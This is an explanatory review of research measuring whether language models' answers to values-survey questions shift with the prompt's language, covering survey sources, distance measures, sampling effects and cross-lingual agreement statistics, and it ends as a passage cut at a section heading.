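# Measuring whether a language model's stated values shift with the language of the prompt

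## What it means for a model's answers to shift with the language of the prompt

Large language models are programs that learn from vast amounts of text how to continue the text a user gives them, and the widely used ones work in dozens of languages. Researchers have asked these models questions from opinion surveys, about topics such as religion, gender roles and trust in government, and compared the answers with those of the people surveyed. Some of this research varies the prompt language, meaning the language of the question and its answer options. If a model gives one answer in English and another in Arabic, researchers can check whether the Arabic answer is closer than the English one to what people in an Arabic-speaking country told interviewers.

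In *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models*, Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) asked a model from Anthropic, the AI company where they worked, whether people should be able to make public statements that call for violent protests, or whether the government should be able to prevent such statements in some circumstances. In Turkey, 57% of survey respondents said the government should be able to prevent them. The model gave the same answer when asked in English with "How would someone from Turkey answer" in front of the question. When asked in Turkish, with no mention of Turkey, it chose free speech and called expression a fundamental human right.

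The answer changed, and the Turkish one went against the Turkish majority. But the pair is weak evidence about the effect of language, because the English prompt named Turkey and the Turkish prompt did not. The answer options also differed in meaning. The English option says the government "should be able to prevent" such statements, while the Turkish option, which the model itself translated, means roughly that the government *can* prevent them. There is also only one reply to each prompt, and the model might not repeat it.

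Before calling such a difference a language effect, a researcher would have to show that it exceeds the noise floor (the difference between two sets of answers in the same language), that both versions ask the same thing, and that nothing else in the prompt differs. To claim a shift toward a culture, the researcher would also have to show that the answers move toward those of the matching country (one whose people mainly speak the prompt language), and more than they move toward those of other countries.

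### Where the human answers come from

Most of this research takes its human answers from the World Values Survey (WVS), which the political scientist Ronald Inglehart and his team started in 1981. It grew out of the European Values Study (EVS) and has since run in more than 120 societies. For each wave, an international team writes a master questionnaire in English, and local teams translate it and interview a nationally representative sample of at least 1,200 adults. The WVS has completed seven waves and the EVS five, according to the World Values Survey's *WVS/EVS trend 1981-2022*. Many questions appear in both surveys, and anyone can join the two files into the Integrated Values Surveys, which cover 1981 to 2022. The most recent round has more than 150,000 respondents from 90 countries and regions, according to the European Values Study's *Joint EVS/WVS Dataset 2017-2022, EVS Trend File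 1981-2017, and Integrated Values Surveys*.

For each question, the human reference distribution is the share of a country's respondents who chose each option. When interviewers asked people to choose between a good democracy and a strong economy, 41.2% of Americans preferred the economy, as did 48.7% of Turks and 83.1% of Russians. Two studies can use slightly different distributions for the same country and question because they process the responses differently. Durmus and colleagues weight respondents equally and keep "don't know" as an option on some questions. Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues (2026), in *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment*, apply the survey's weights, which correct for groups that the sample over- or under-represents, and drop respondents who gave no substantive answer.

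Respondents to Geert Hofstede's *Values Survey Module* (VSM) imagine an ideal job and rate the importance of its features from 1 ("of utmost importance") to 5. Their average answers to these and other items feed into country scores on six dimensions of culture, such as individualism. The VSM is meant only for comparing matched samples from two or more societies, not for comparing individuals. A language model is neither a society nor a matched sample, so the meaning of a model's VSM score is doubtful. The VSM also has problems when used with people. Hofstede's site publishes the translations that researchers send in without quality control. When Eriksson and Gerlach (2021) tested three scales of the 2013 version in 57 countries, the country scores correlated only weakly with existing scores for the same dimensions.

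All of these surveys group people by country, while the experiments change the language, and languages do not correspond one-to-one with countries. Wedgwood and colleagues draw their Arabic-speaking respondents from Egypt, Jordan and Morocco, their English-speaking ones from Great Britain, Kenya and the United States, and their Spanish-speaking ones from Argentina, Colombia and Mexico. Their only French-speaking respondents are Canadian. If Kenyans and Britons disagree on a question, one English answer cannot be close to both groups' answers. For prompts that name no country, Wedgwood and colleagues therefore compare the model with people interviewed in the prompt's language, whatever their country.

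Liu, Kaneko and Chu (2025), in *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion*, take another approach and keep only countries that the WVS surveyed in a single language. This excludes places like Singapore, where respondents may see the questionnaire in Chinese, English or Malay. Twelve Spanish-speaking countries still remained, and they picked three. In some places, no selection rule helps. *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* (2026) includes Nigeria with English as its language, and notes that language and country are inseparable there.

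### What counts as the model's answer

Unlike a survey respondent, who ticks one box, a model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word) at each step of its reply, and software then draws one. A setting called temperature, T, controls the draw. The software raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to sum to one. At T = 1 the probabilities don't change. Lower values favour the most likely token, and at T = 0 the software always takes it, so repeated answers are nearly always the same.

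Researchers obtain a model's answer distribution, the counterpart of the human one, in several ways. Durmus and colleagues start the model's reply for it, up to an opening bracket, and record the probability of each option letter coming next. *People Are Not Just Their Countries* (2026) asks every question 20 times at default settings. Liu and colleagues have the model write out percentages for all the options, because they consider token probabilities poorly calibrated.

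The apparent size of a shift depends on how the model's answer is measured. Suppose a model gives option A a probability of 60% in English and 45% in another language, with option B taking the rest. Measured in probabilities, the shift is 15 points. At temperature 0, the answer changes from always A to always B. With a majority vote over five answers at temperature 0.7, A wins the vote about 75% of the time in English and 37% in the other language. A fall from 95% to 55% is a much larger change in probability, but it does not show up at temperature 0 because A is the likelier option in both languages.

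Studies also differ in what they ask the model to do. Some ask the survey question directly and treat the reply as the model's own answer. Others ask the model to answer as someone from a given country ("Answer as if you are from Kenya") or to predict what someone from that country would say. The prompt's language may not affect these tasks in the same way. There is no clear reason why a model's own answer should change because a user writes in Turkish, since that user may live in Berlin. But a prediction has a right answer, and the language might make the model more or less likely to give it.

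A model that knows exactly how a population would answer, but has to predict a single option, will name the most common one every time, so its answers will vary less than the population's. An inaccurate prediction can also put far too much weight on one option. When asked whether sex between unmarried adults is morally acceptable, the model that Durmus and colleagues studied gave "morally unacceptable" a probability of 0.8%. When asked how someone from Russia would answer, it gave that option 73.9%, though only about 31% of Russians chose it. The answer moved in the right direction but ended up further from the Russian figure than it had been before.

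Asking a model to answer as a person from a particular country, or to predict how such a person would answer, requires a country cue, an explicit mention of a country or nationality. Researchers can vary this cue separately from the language of the prompt. *Made-in China, Thinking in America* (2025) does this by prompting the model in English or entirely in Chinese and, in each language, giving it a Chinese persona, an American persona or no persona.

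### Two early results that disagree

The usual starting points for this literature are the experiments by Durmus and colleagues and by AlKhamissi and colleagues (2024, *Investigating Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models*), which seem to reach opposite conclusions. The experimental designs are still instructive, although the models tested are now obsolete.

Durmus and colleagues collected 2,556 multiple-choice questions, 2,203 from the Pew Research Center's Global Attitudes surveys and 353 from the WVS. They tested one model, whose training text was mostly English and whose human feedback came mainly from North Americans. They scored the model's similarity to each country as one minus the Jensen-Shannon distance between their answer distributions, averaged over the questions. For the language experiment, the model translated the questions into Russian, Chinese and Turkish. Native speakers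 rated 100 of the translations, with averages between 4.62 and 4.88 out of 5. The translated prompts contained no country cue. Even in Russian, the model's answers remained more similar to those from the United States, Canada and some European countries than to those from Russia. When asked in English how someone from Russia would respond, the model gave answers closest to Russia's.

The paper describes the language result in two ways that are not equivalent. According to the abstract, translating the prompts does not necessarily make the answers *most* similar to those of the language's speakers, but according to the body, it does not make them *more* similar. The Russian example supports the first statement but does not establish the second, because the model's answers could have moved some way toward Russia's and still ended up nearer to those of the United States.

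AlKhamissi and colleagues studied Egypt and the United States, using prompts in English and Arabic. They chose 30 WVS questions, had ChatGPT write four paraphrases of each, and had native speakers correct the machine translations into Arabic. They then matched 303 Egyptian respondents with 303 Americans of the same sex, age, social class, education and marital status. Every prompt described one of these people ("Imagine you are a married male from Fayoum, Egypt"). They took the majority vote over five replies at temperature 0.7 and compared it with that respondent's own answer. Their hard score is accuracy, while the soft score gives partial credit on ordered scales, so an answer one step away on a four-point scale gets two thirds of a point. They left out cases in which the matched Egyptian and American had given the same answer, since those cases don't help measure the difference between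 the two countries.

| Soft score, out of 100 | Egyptians, English prompt | Egyptians, Arabic prompt | Americans, English prompt | Americans, Arabic prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 47.1 | 50.2 | 66.0 | 63.8 |
| AceGPT-Chat | 46.2 | 49.5 | 54.6 | 51.1 |
| LLaMA-2-Chat | 48.0 | 44.7 | 63.9 | 62.3 |
| mT0-XXL | 45.2 | 46.7 | 53.2 | 57.8 |

AlKhamissi and colleagues conclude that models align better with a culture when the prompt is in its dominant language. In their results, this holds for GPT-3.5 and AceGPT-Chat, on both scores and for both countries. But LLaMA-2-Chat matched Egyptians worse in Arabic, and the multilingual mT0-XXL matched Americans better in Arabic than in English. mT0-XXL's small gain on Egyptians with Arabic prompts also becomes a loss on the hard score. The gains are modest, at around three points, and much of GPT-3.5's gain comes from the exclusion rule. Over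 all responses, its soft score for Egyptians rises only from 52.7 to 53.5. GPT-3.5 matched Americans much better than Egyptians in both languages.

The country cue is probably the most important difference between the two designs. AlKhamissi and colleagues used personas that named Egypt in both languages, so they measured what Arabic adds when the prompt already specifies whom to imitate. Durmus and colleagues measured the effect of language by itself. Both findings could be true of the same model. But the country cue cannot fully explain why the findings differ, since Liu and colleagues later reported gains from prompt language both with and without a persona.

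The models' training is another possible explanation, and AlKhamissi and colleagues offer something close to a controlled comparison. AceGPT-Chat is LLaMA-2-Chat with further training on Arabic and English text. Switching to Arabic lowered LLaMA-2-Chat's score on the Egyptian survey by 3.3 points but raised AceGPT-Chat's by 3.3. This explanation would also fit the model that Durmus and colleagues tested, which had learned mostly from English and whose answers did not follow the language of the prompt. However, mT0-XXL is evidence against treating this as a general rule.

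Differences in measurement may explain some of the remaining disagreement. Jensen-Shannon distance ignores the order of the options, so a model's move from "strongly disagree" to "disagree" doesn't count as coming closer to a population that mostly agrees, whereas it would improve the soft score. One study compared national distributions, the other compared individual people, and English is the only language they share. AlKhamissi and colleagues also acknowledge that they prompted in Modern Standard Arabic, which Egyptians do not use in daily conversation. Because no experiment varies these differences one at a time, the disagreement between the two papers is not evidence that either is wrong.

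### What a "partial shift" can refer to

Many later papers report a partial shift, meaning that the model's answers move only part of the way toward the matching country's. The phrase can refer to several quantities. On the free-speech question, 57% of Turkish respondents chose the government. Suppose a model chooses it 20% of the time in English and 30% of the time in Turkish (the model's figures are invented).

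Closeness is how near the model's answers are to the human ones, and in Turkish they are still 27 points apart. Cross-lingual agreement compares the model's answers in the two languages, which differ by 10 points, and requires no survey data. Movement is how far changing the language shifts the model's answers toward the human ones. The gap was 37 points in English, so switching to Turkish closed about 27% of it. With one question and two options, movement follows directly from the other figures. Across a hundred questions it may not, because some answers can move toward the human ones while others move away, and the net gain can be zero even when agreement between the languages is poor. Wedgwood and colleagues therefore score the size and direction of the change separately.

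The shift is specific if it moved the model's answers toward those of Turks in particular. If 60% of Germans would also choose the government, the Turkish prompt also brought the model 10 points closer to Germans, and the result is just as consistent with a model that becomes more cautious about violent speech in any language other than English. Only questions that Turks and other populations answer differently can distinguish the two explanations.

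The Russian result from Durmus and colleagues concerns closeness, specifically which country came closest. AlKhamissi and colleagues measured movement and made a limited check of specificity. For GPT-3.5 and AceGPT-Chat, switching to Arabic improved the match with Egyptians and worsened it with Americans. The study compared only two countries, so it doesn't show whether Arabic would have improved the match with Jordanians or Moroccans as much.

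## Distance between a model's answers and a country's survey answers

To report how close a model's answers are to a country's, a researcher has to turn two sets of percentages into one number. For a question with k options, let P = (p₁, …, pₖ) be the human reference distribution and Q = (q₁, …, qₖ) the model answer distribution. Researchers commonly use several formulas to compare P and Q, and the choice of formula can change which of two models, or which of two prompt languages, comes closer to the country's answers.

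### From averages to whole distributions

The simplest method compares averages. With the options numbered from 1 to k, the average human answer is h = Σ i·pᵢ, the average model answer is m = Σ i·qᵢ, and the difference of means is m − h. Its sign shows whether the model sits above or below the population on the scale. To combine n questions, researchers rescale the answers to run from 0 to 1 and take the mean squared difference:

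MSD = (1/n) Σ (m − h)², summed over the questions.

Squaring removes the sign and gives large errors more weight, so one question with an error of 0.5 adds as much as 25 questions with errors of 0.1. Both measures ignore how the answers spread around the average, so they treat a country split evenly between the two ends of a scale the same as one where everybody picks the middle. Averages also make no sense for unordered options, such as a list of national priorities.

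The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence compares the shares option by option:

KL(P‖Q) = Σ pᵢ log₂(pᵢ / qᵢ).

KL divergence is zero when the distributions are identical, and it is measured in bits when calculated with base-2 logarithms. KL(P‖Q) and KL(Q‖P) generally differ, so a study has to state which it uses. KL(P‖Q) is infinite if the model never gives an answer that some people gave, which happens easily when a study collects only a few replies from the model. Researchers can avoid this by adding a small amount to every option, but the result then depends on the amount.

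The Jensen-Shannon (JS) divergence avoids both problems by comparing each distribution with their midpoint, M = (P + Q)/2:

JS(P, Q) = ½ KL(P‖M) + ½ KL(Q‖M).

The Jensen-Shannon divergence is symmetric and lies between 0 and 1 bit, and the Jensen-Shannon distance is its square root. Durmus and colleagues used the distance, as did *CultureBank* (2024) when it reused their questions, while *Are Large Language Models Consistent over Value-laden Questions?* (2024) used the divergence. A divergence of 0.04 is a distance of 0.20, so the same pair of distributions can have a "similarity" of 0.96 in one paper and 0.80 in another.

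KL ignores the order of the options, just as JS does. For that reason Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023), in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, chose the 1-Wasserstein distance, also known as the earth mover's distance, which is the least amount of moving that turns one distribution into the other. Moving all the answers by one option costs 1, and moving a tenth of them by two options costs 0.2. For options numbered in order, the formula is

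W(P, Q) = Σ |F(j) − G(j)|, for j from 1 to k − 1,

where F(j) is the share of people who chose option j or a lower one, and G(j) is the same share for the model. The largest possible value is k − 1, so Santurkar and colleagues score each question as 1 − W/(k − 1) and average over questions. They applied this score to 1,498 questions from the Pew Research Center's American Trends Panel, nine models and 60 groups of Americans.

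The Wasserstein distance treats neighbouring options as equally far apart, so the step from "agree" to "disagree" counts the same as the step from "agree" to "agree strongly". It also requires every option to have a position on the scale. Santurkar and colleagues left out refusals and compared them separately, and they placed a final option such as "Neither" at the average of the others. For unordered options, *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (Williams, Weeber and colleagues, 2026) instead uses the total variation distance, ½ Σ |pᵢ − qᵢ|, which is the share of answers that would have to change for the distributions to match.

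### One question, three ways of answering it

Suppose 40% of a country's respondents choose option 1 on a four-point question, 30% option 2, 20% option 3 and 10% option 4. Their average answer is 2.0. The table compares them with a model that always picks option 2, one that always picks option 1 and one that picks each option a quarter of the time.

| Model's answers | Difference of means | KL(Q‖P), bits | JS divergence, bits | JS distance | Wasserstein distance |
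|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always option 2 | 0 | 1.74 | 0.49 | 0.70 | 0.8 |
| Always option 1 | −1.0 | 1.32 | 0.40 | 0.63 | 1.0 |
| Uniform | 0.5 | 0.18 | 0.04 | 0.20 | 0.5 |

The model that always picks option 2 matches the human average exactly, while the uniform model's average is half a point off. But the uniform model is closer to the human answers by both JS divergence and Wasserstein distance, because its answers are only somewhat too high on the scale, whereas the model that always picks option 2 shows none of the disagreement among the people.

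The ranking of the two constant models also depends on the measure. The model that always picks option 1 is closer to the country under KL and JS, because more people chose that option, while the model that always picks option 2 is closer under the Wasserstein distance, because option 2 lies nearer to most of the other answers. A change of prompt language that moved a model from option 1 to option 2 would therefore count as movement toward this country under the Wasserstein distance and away from it under KL and JS.

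### Distance on a cultural map

Some studies place models and countries on the Inglehart-Welzel cultural map instead of comparing answers question by question. The map has one axis from traditional to secular-rational values and another from survival to self-expression values. A country's position comes from ten indicators in the Integrated Values Surveys, including happiness, trust in other people, national pride, the importance of God, and whether abortion and homosexuality are justifiable. *Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models* (2023) introduced this comparison, which later papers follow.

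Nguyen and Ahmad (2026), in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, rebuilt the map from 88 countries. They averaged each country's answers, standardised the averages and applied principal component analysis, a technique that finds the weighted combinations of items along which the countries differ most. They rescaled the first two components to match the published map (x = 1.81·PC₁ + 0.38 and y = 1.61·PC₂ − 0.01) and ran the models' answers through the same steps. If a model lands at (x, y) and a country at (x′, y′), the Euclidean distance between them is

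d = √((x − x′)² + (y − y′)²).

*Prompt Programming for Cultural Bias and Alignment of Large Language Models* (2026) uses this distance to measure the effect of a country cue, subtracting the distance with the cue from the distance without it. The same subtraction would work for a change of prompt language. But coordinates from different papers are not always interchangeable. *Accurate in space, unreliable in time* (2026), for example, weights the items on each axis equally so that the calculation is the same for people and models.

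The map covers only the ten indicators, and it uses averages, so it doesn't show disagreement within a population. Errors on the same axis can also cancel, so a model that is too religious on one item and too permissive on another can land exactly on a country whose people it matches on neither. A model that declines to answer a question has no position on the map. Llama 3.1 8B refused the questions on homosexuality and abortion, and AceGPT-7B refused the one on national pride, so Nguyen and Ahmad could not place either model. If a model refused in only one language, it would have a position in the other but nothing to compare it with.

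A model's position on the map also depends on the wording of the prompt. Nguyen and Ahmad told each model in English to answer as a human being, in a neutral, friendly or combative tone. Changing the tone moved Mistral-7B by as much as 2.41 map units, a distance comparable to that between countries, but moved Qwen2.5-3B by only 0.11. A two-unit shift after a change of language would therefore be weak evidence about culture.

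### What the choice of measure does to real results

Libovický (2026), in *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions*, applied several measures to the same answers. Four models with seven to nine billion parameters (LLaMA 3, Mistral, EuroLLM and Qwen 2.5) answered 143 WVS questions in English, German and Czech. The prompts contained no country cue. The instructions were either to give only a number or to justify the answer step by step first (chain-of-thought prompting). Libovický compared the models' answers with those of people in the United States, the United Kingdom, Czechia, Germany, Iran and China.

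Across all models, languages and countries, the correlation between mean squared difference and KL divergence was 0.47, or 0.72 when computed on ranks. The abstract calls this correlation weak, but it is moderate to strong. It was weak only for LLaMA 3, at 0.28, or 0.39 on ranks. For Mistral it was strong, at 0.83, or 0.93 on ranks, so a researcher who studied only Mistral could conclude that the choice of measure hardly matters.

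The choice of distance measure matters a lot for LLaMA 3. The mean squared difference between pairs of the six countries runs from 0.009 (United States and United Kingdom) to 0.069 (Germany and Iran), and the KL divergence runs from 0.07 to 0.44. With English chain-of-thought prompts and random sampling, LLaMA 3 differed from Americans by 0.059 in mean squared difference, about as much as a culturally distant country does, but its KL divergence from them was 1.47, more than three times the largest between any two of the countries. *A Framework for Using and Evaluating LLMs as Surrogate Experts* (2026) found a similar disagreement between measures in surveys about security. The models' answer distributions were close to the human ones under JS divergence, but most models fit much worse under a chi-square score.

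The method used to draw answers from a model also changes the distances. Libovický compared greedy decoding (the equivalent of temperature 0) with sampling at temperature 0.7. With English prompts and American survey data, greedy decoding gave the larger mean squared difference for all four models and both kinds of prompt. For Mistral with chain-of-thought prompts, the difference was 0.188 with greedy decoding and 0.022 with sampling. Part of the reason is that a single whole-number answer can rarely be close to a national average such as 2.4.

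The decoding method even changed whether prompting in a country's language appeared to bring a model's answers closer to that country's survey answers. Libovický calculated the correlation between alignment and whether the prompt language matched the country. For Qwen with number-only prompts, scored by mean squared difference against the Western countries, the correlation was 0.46 under greedy decoding and −0.26 under sampling.

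Libovický recommends using chain-of-thought prompts, sampling and several measures at once. Mean squared difference estimates settled after about 100 samples, while KL divergence needed several hundred; most earlier studies had used between one and ten. Libovický recommends "dozens" of samples in the abstract and at least 100 in the conclusion. The higher figure fits the results better, especially because small samples tend to inflate distances between distributions. The advice on chain-of-thought prompting is less well supported. Such prompting brought Mistral's answers closer to Americans' under sampling but moved EuroLLM's further away, from 0.059 to 0.125. In any case, a closer match does not by itself show that a prompt gives a more accurate measurement. Libovický's better argument for chain-of-thought prompting is that people normally use these models to write more than a single digit.

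### Why random answers can look like agreement

In the four-option example, the uniform model came closest to the population on every measure except the difference of means, even though it contains no information about any population. This complicates comparisons between languages, because a model may understand questions less well in a language that was rare in its training text, and so may answer more randomly.

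Random answers could look like a shift in values. On the question about democracy and the economy, Durmus and colleagues found that their model, asked in English, gave "a strong economy" a probability of only 1.35%. If it had chosen at random between the two options in Turkish, its 50% would have almost exactly matched the Turkish figure of 48.7%. Random answers in Russian would have cut the gap with Russians from 82 points to 33, which would look like a partial shift.

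Making a model's answers more random brings them closer to those of a divided population, but moves them away from those of a united population that the model already matched. Suppose 80% of a country's people choose option 2 on a four-point question, 10% choose option 1, and 5% choose each of the other two. A model that always picks option 2 has a Wasserstein distance of 0.25 from the country's answers, while a model that picks uniformly at random has a distance of 0.75. Division is usually measured by entropy, H(P) = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ, which researchers often divide by log₂ k, where k is the number of options, so that it equals 1 when all options are equally popular.

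The main source for this artefact in survey research on language models is Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner's *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models* (2023). They put 25 questions from the US Census Bureau's American Community Survey to 43 models, ranging from GPT-2 to GPT-4. The questions concern facts such as employment, health insurance and income. They read the answers from the probabilities of the option letters and averaged over different orders of the options, to remove the effect of the models' preference for particular letters and positions.

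After this correction, models without instruction tuning (later training to follow requests) gave nearly uniform answers to every question. Instruction-tuned models varied more, but their answers were still closer to uniform than to those of the US population or any state. GPT-4 resembled the human populations most, but its answers were closer to the census than to uniform on only 6 of the 25 questions.

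Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues then ranked the states by their similarity to each model. The models largely agreed on the ranking, and the states with the highest-entropy answers ranked as most similar. If a model answers uniformly, its distance from a population depends only on how uneven that population's answers are, so the ranking reflects only differences between the states. The pattern also appeared with the opinion questions and similarity scores of Santurkar and colleagues, and with those of Durmus and colleagues, which cover about 60 national populations. It offers another explanation for Santurkar and colleagues' earlier finding that untuned models best matched Americans who were moderate, had lower incomes, or were Protestant or Catholic, since those groups had the most evenly divided answers in their categories.

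Santurkar and colleagues found that ada, one of the smallest models they tested, had the highest score for all five ideological groups, from very conservative to very liberal. A simpler explanation than better representation is that ada's answers were spread out. It is unlikely that ada represented both conservatives and liberals better than much larger models did.

On the American opinion questions, Llama 2 70B Chat and two Llama 3 Instruct models did not follow the entropy pattern before the correction for option order. The method relies on the probability of a single letter, which may not reflect what a tuned model would write.

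Hu, Baumann and colleagues (2025), in *SimBench*, provide a later test with a different method. They described a group of people to each of 45 models and asked for the group's answers, with tuned models writing out percentages. The questions came from 20 datasets of surveys and behavioural experiments. In its basic form, their score measures how far a model improves on a uniform answer U:

S = 100 × (1 − TV(P, Q) / TV(P, U)),

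where TV is the total variation distance. A perfect prediction scores 100 and a uniform one 0. In the four-option example, the model that always picks option 2 would score −250, despite matching the mean. (For the published scores, the denominator is an average over each dataset, which avoids dividing by zero when people's answers are evenly split.)

The best model in the study, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored 40.8, which means its error was about two fifths lower than the uniform answer's. Capable models can therefore do clearly better than random answers when the prompt names the population, which the earlier results did not suggest. Uniform answers are still hard for weaker models to beat, since most models scored below 20 and ten scored below zero.

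Hu and colleagues also compared 13 models before and after instruction tuning. Tuning raised scores by up to 40 points on questions where people largely agreed. The gain shrank steadily as human disagreement grew, and tuning lowered scores once the normalised entropy of human answers passed about 0.8. Tuned models concentrate their answers on few options, so on divisive questions, anything that spreads those answers out could bring them closer to a population's, even if it carries no information about that population.

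These studies used English prompts, so they establish the artefact but not its size in weakly supported languages. It could produce a pattern seen in Libovický's tables. When the chain-of-thought prompts changed from English to Czech, with sampling, the KL divergence between LLaMA 3's answers and survey respondents' answers fell for all six countries. It fell from 1.70 to 1.11 for Czech respondents, but it fell most for Chinese respondents, from 1.93 to 1.27, so the change was not a specifically Czech shift. Libovický did not report the entropy of the model's answers in each language, so it is unclear whether they had only become more spread out. A study that reported entropy and checked whether the gains were concentrated on divisive questions could distinguish greater spread from a real shift toward the survey answers.

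### Whether the answers hang together

All the distances so far compare answers one question at a time and then average the results, so they miss correlations between people's answers to different questions. For example, someone who wants religion to play a larger role in society is also more likely to think that mothers of young children should stay at home. A model could match the national percentages on both questions without reproducing that correlation.

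Libovický's self-correlation distance checks for such connections. For the survey, Libovický calculated the correlation between every pair of questions across respondents, which gives a table of correlations, R. For the model, each complete run through the questionnaire stood in for one respondent, giving a second table, S. The distance is the Frobenius norm of their difference:

‖R − S‖ = √(Σ (rᵢⱼ − sᵢⱼ)²), summed over all pairs of questions i and j.

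The norm of a single table measures how strongly the answers correlate with one another overall. The published norms must have been rescaled, because the value for Americans is 1.66, and the correlations of 143 questions with themselves would alone give a norm of about 12. The published numbers are therefore informative only when compared with one another.

With English chain-of-thought prompts and sampling, Mistral had a mean squared difference of 0.022 from Americans and a KL divergence of 0.26, the lowest of any model. But its self-correlation distance from Americans was 1.62, one of its worst results on that measure, whereas Americans differ from the other five populations by only 0.78 to 0.95. Its norm was 2.80, so its answers were much more strongly correlated with one another than those of real people. LLaMA 3 matched the American percentages less well but came closer to the American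 correlations, with a distance of 1.29 and a norm of 1.70.

Libovický takes this to mean that models produce overly rigid, typical sets of opinions. The study's design may have contributed to the rigidity. Each run put all the questions in a single conversation, so the model could see its earlier answers and stay consistent with them, whereas survey respondents have to rely on memory.

The self-correlation distance has its own version of the uniformity artefact. A model whose answers are uncorrelated with one another will be closest to the country whose people's answers are most weakly correlated. With number-only English prompts, LLaMA 3 had a low norm of 0.90. Its distances were between 0.93 and 0.96 from Germany, Iran and China, which have the lowest norms of the six countries (1.06 to 1.13), and 1.26 from the United States. The apparent similarity to Iran may therefore mean only that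 both sets of answers are weakly correlated.

Williams and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about question-by-question distances with a different calculation. They used 193 WVS questions and ten groups, including Germans, Americans, women and conservatives. To make the small model phi-3 answer like each group, they either described the group in the prompt or used versions of the model further trained on Reddit posts by the group's members. The extra training brought the answer percentages closer to the survey for eight of the ten groups.

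They then averaged each group's answers to each question and calculated which questions' averages rose and fell together across the groups. The correlation between the model's pattern and the human one was 0.09 for the retrained versions and 0.16 for the prompted ones, so retraining, which did better on percentages, did slightly worse here. Both correlations are very low, given that two random halves of the survey data correlated at 0.999 and shuffled data at about zero.

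This calculation uses differences between groups rather than between individuals, so researchers could apply it to prompt languages by treating each language as a group. They could then check whether a model also shows more respect for authority in the languages where it gives more religious answers, as a comparison of the matching countries would suggest. Williams and colleagues suggest that prompts in a region's own language might improve the match, but they tested only English.

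## Agreement between a model's answers in different languages

The distances described so far all need survey data, but cross-lingual agreement needs only the model's own answers, so researchers can measure it on any set of questions. It can show that the answers change with the language of the prompt, but not whether they move closer to any population's answers.

### Matching answers and matching by chance

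The simplest measure is the exact-match rate, the share of questions that get the same answer in both languages. A high rate is hard to interpret when the model gives almost every question the same answer. Cohen's kappa allows for this:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ),

where pₒ is the observed match rate and pₑ is the rate that would arise by chance if each language kept its own share of each option but the answers were otherwise unrelated. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement at the chance level. The table shows two invented sets of 100 statements that a model accepts or rejects in German and in Czech.

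| | Accepted in both | Accepted only in German | Accepted only in Czech | Rejected in both | Match rate | Chance rate | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lopsided answers | 90 | 5 | 5 | 0 | 90% | 90.5% | −0.05 |
| Balanced answers | 45 | 5 | 5 | 45 | 90% | 50% | 0.80 |

If a model accepts 95 of 100 statements in each of two languages, unrelated answers would match on 0.95 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.05 = 90.5% of statements, so a match rate of 90% is no better than chance. At that rate, the model accepts in one language every statement it rejects in the other.

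Kappa can be near zero even when the model's answers are stable. The model may have accepted 95 statements because hardly anyone would reject them, or because it tends to accept whatever it reads. Reversing the wording of half the statements would help distinguish these explanations. A reader needs the match rate, kappa and the share of answers on each option, since none of them is informative enough alone.

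Fleiss' kappa extends the idea to more than two languages by counting matching pairs of languages. If a model gives one answer in seven languages and another in the eighth, 21 of the 28 pairs match (75%). If the languages split four against four, only 12 pairs match (43%). The chance rate is pₑ = Σ p_c², where p_c is option c's share of all the answers, pooled across languages. Pooling raises the chance rate when the model agrees with more statements in one language than in another. If it agrees with 90% of statements in German and 50% in Czech, the chance rate is 50% for Cohen's kappa and 58% for Fleiss', so the same answers get a lower score from Fleiss' kappa. The basic versions of both kappas treat "agree" and "agree strongly" as a complete mismatch, while weighted versions count them as partial agreement.

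### Distances between languages

When a study records the model's full distribution of answers to each question, it can calculate the Jensen-Shannon distance between every pair of languages and average the results. Very different patterns can produce the same average. If four languages give identical answers and a fifth always gives the opposite one, four of the ten pairs have a distance of 1 and the mean is 0.4. The mean is also 0.4 if every pair of languages has a distance of 0.4.

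Related languages can instead raise the average, because a cluster of similar ones contributes many closely matching pairs. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) checks for this, although it studies whether the same benchmark questions are hard in every language. Agreement between the difficulty rankings, measured by Kendall's W (which runs from 0 to 1), was 0.544 across eleven languages on a set of maths problems. Without the six Indo-European languages it was 0.560, so the cluster had not inflated it. A study of values that uses only European languages cannot run this check.

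### Why researchers subtract what all models share

A model's item profile is its list of scores on a set of questions, such as how wrong it rates each of a hundred acts. The correlation between its profiles in two languages shows whether it ranks the acts in the same way. A correlation ignores any constant difference, which is a reason to report the average absolute difference as well. For example, a model that rated every act 0.2 points more harshly in Korean would still have a correlation of 1.

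A bigger problem is that nearly all models rate cruelty as wrong and harmless acts as acceptable. Suppose one model scores three acts 0.9, 0.7 and 0.1 for wrongness, and another scores them 0.9, 0.3 and 0.1. Their profiles correlate at 0.85, although they differ on the only contested act. Subtracting the two models' average score for each act isolates the distinctive part of each profile, leaving zero for the acts on which they agree and +0.2 and −0.2 for the contested one.

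Huang, Lu and Cai (2026), in *Same Judgment, Different Yes*, put moral stories to eight models in six languages, using yes/no and other question formats. Score profiles of the same model in different languages correlated at 0.88 on average, and those of different models in the same language at 0.81. The gap is small because both figures mostly reflect judgments that the models share. When Huang and colleagues subtracted the models' average score on each story in each language, the same model's profiles still correlated at 0.56 across languages. For 39 of the 48 profiles, the closest match was now the same model in another language, compared with 25 before the subtraction and about 5 expected by chance. The count was only 15 when the models answered in free sentences, so the result depends on the answer format.

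The subtraction also removes any language effect that all the models share. If every model gave more traditional answers in Arabic, subtracting the Arabic average would hide that shift. A high correlation after subtraction therefore means that a model keeps its differences from other models across languages, though its answers may still change with the language. The remaining differences also depend on which models are compared, and three of these eight were versions of Claude.

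### From facts to values

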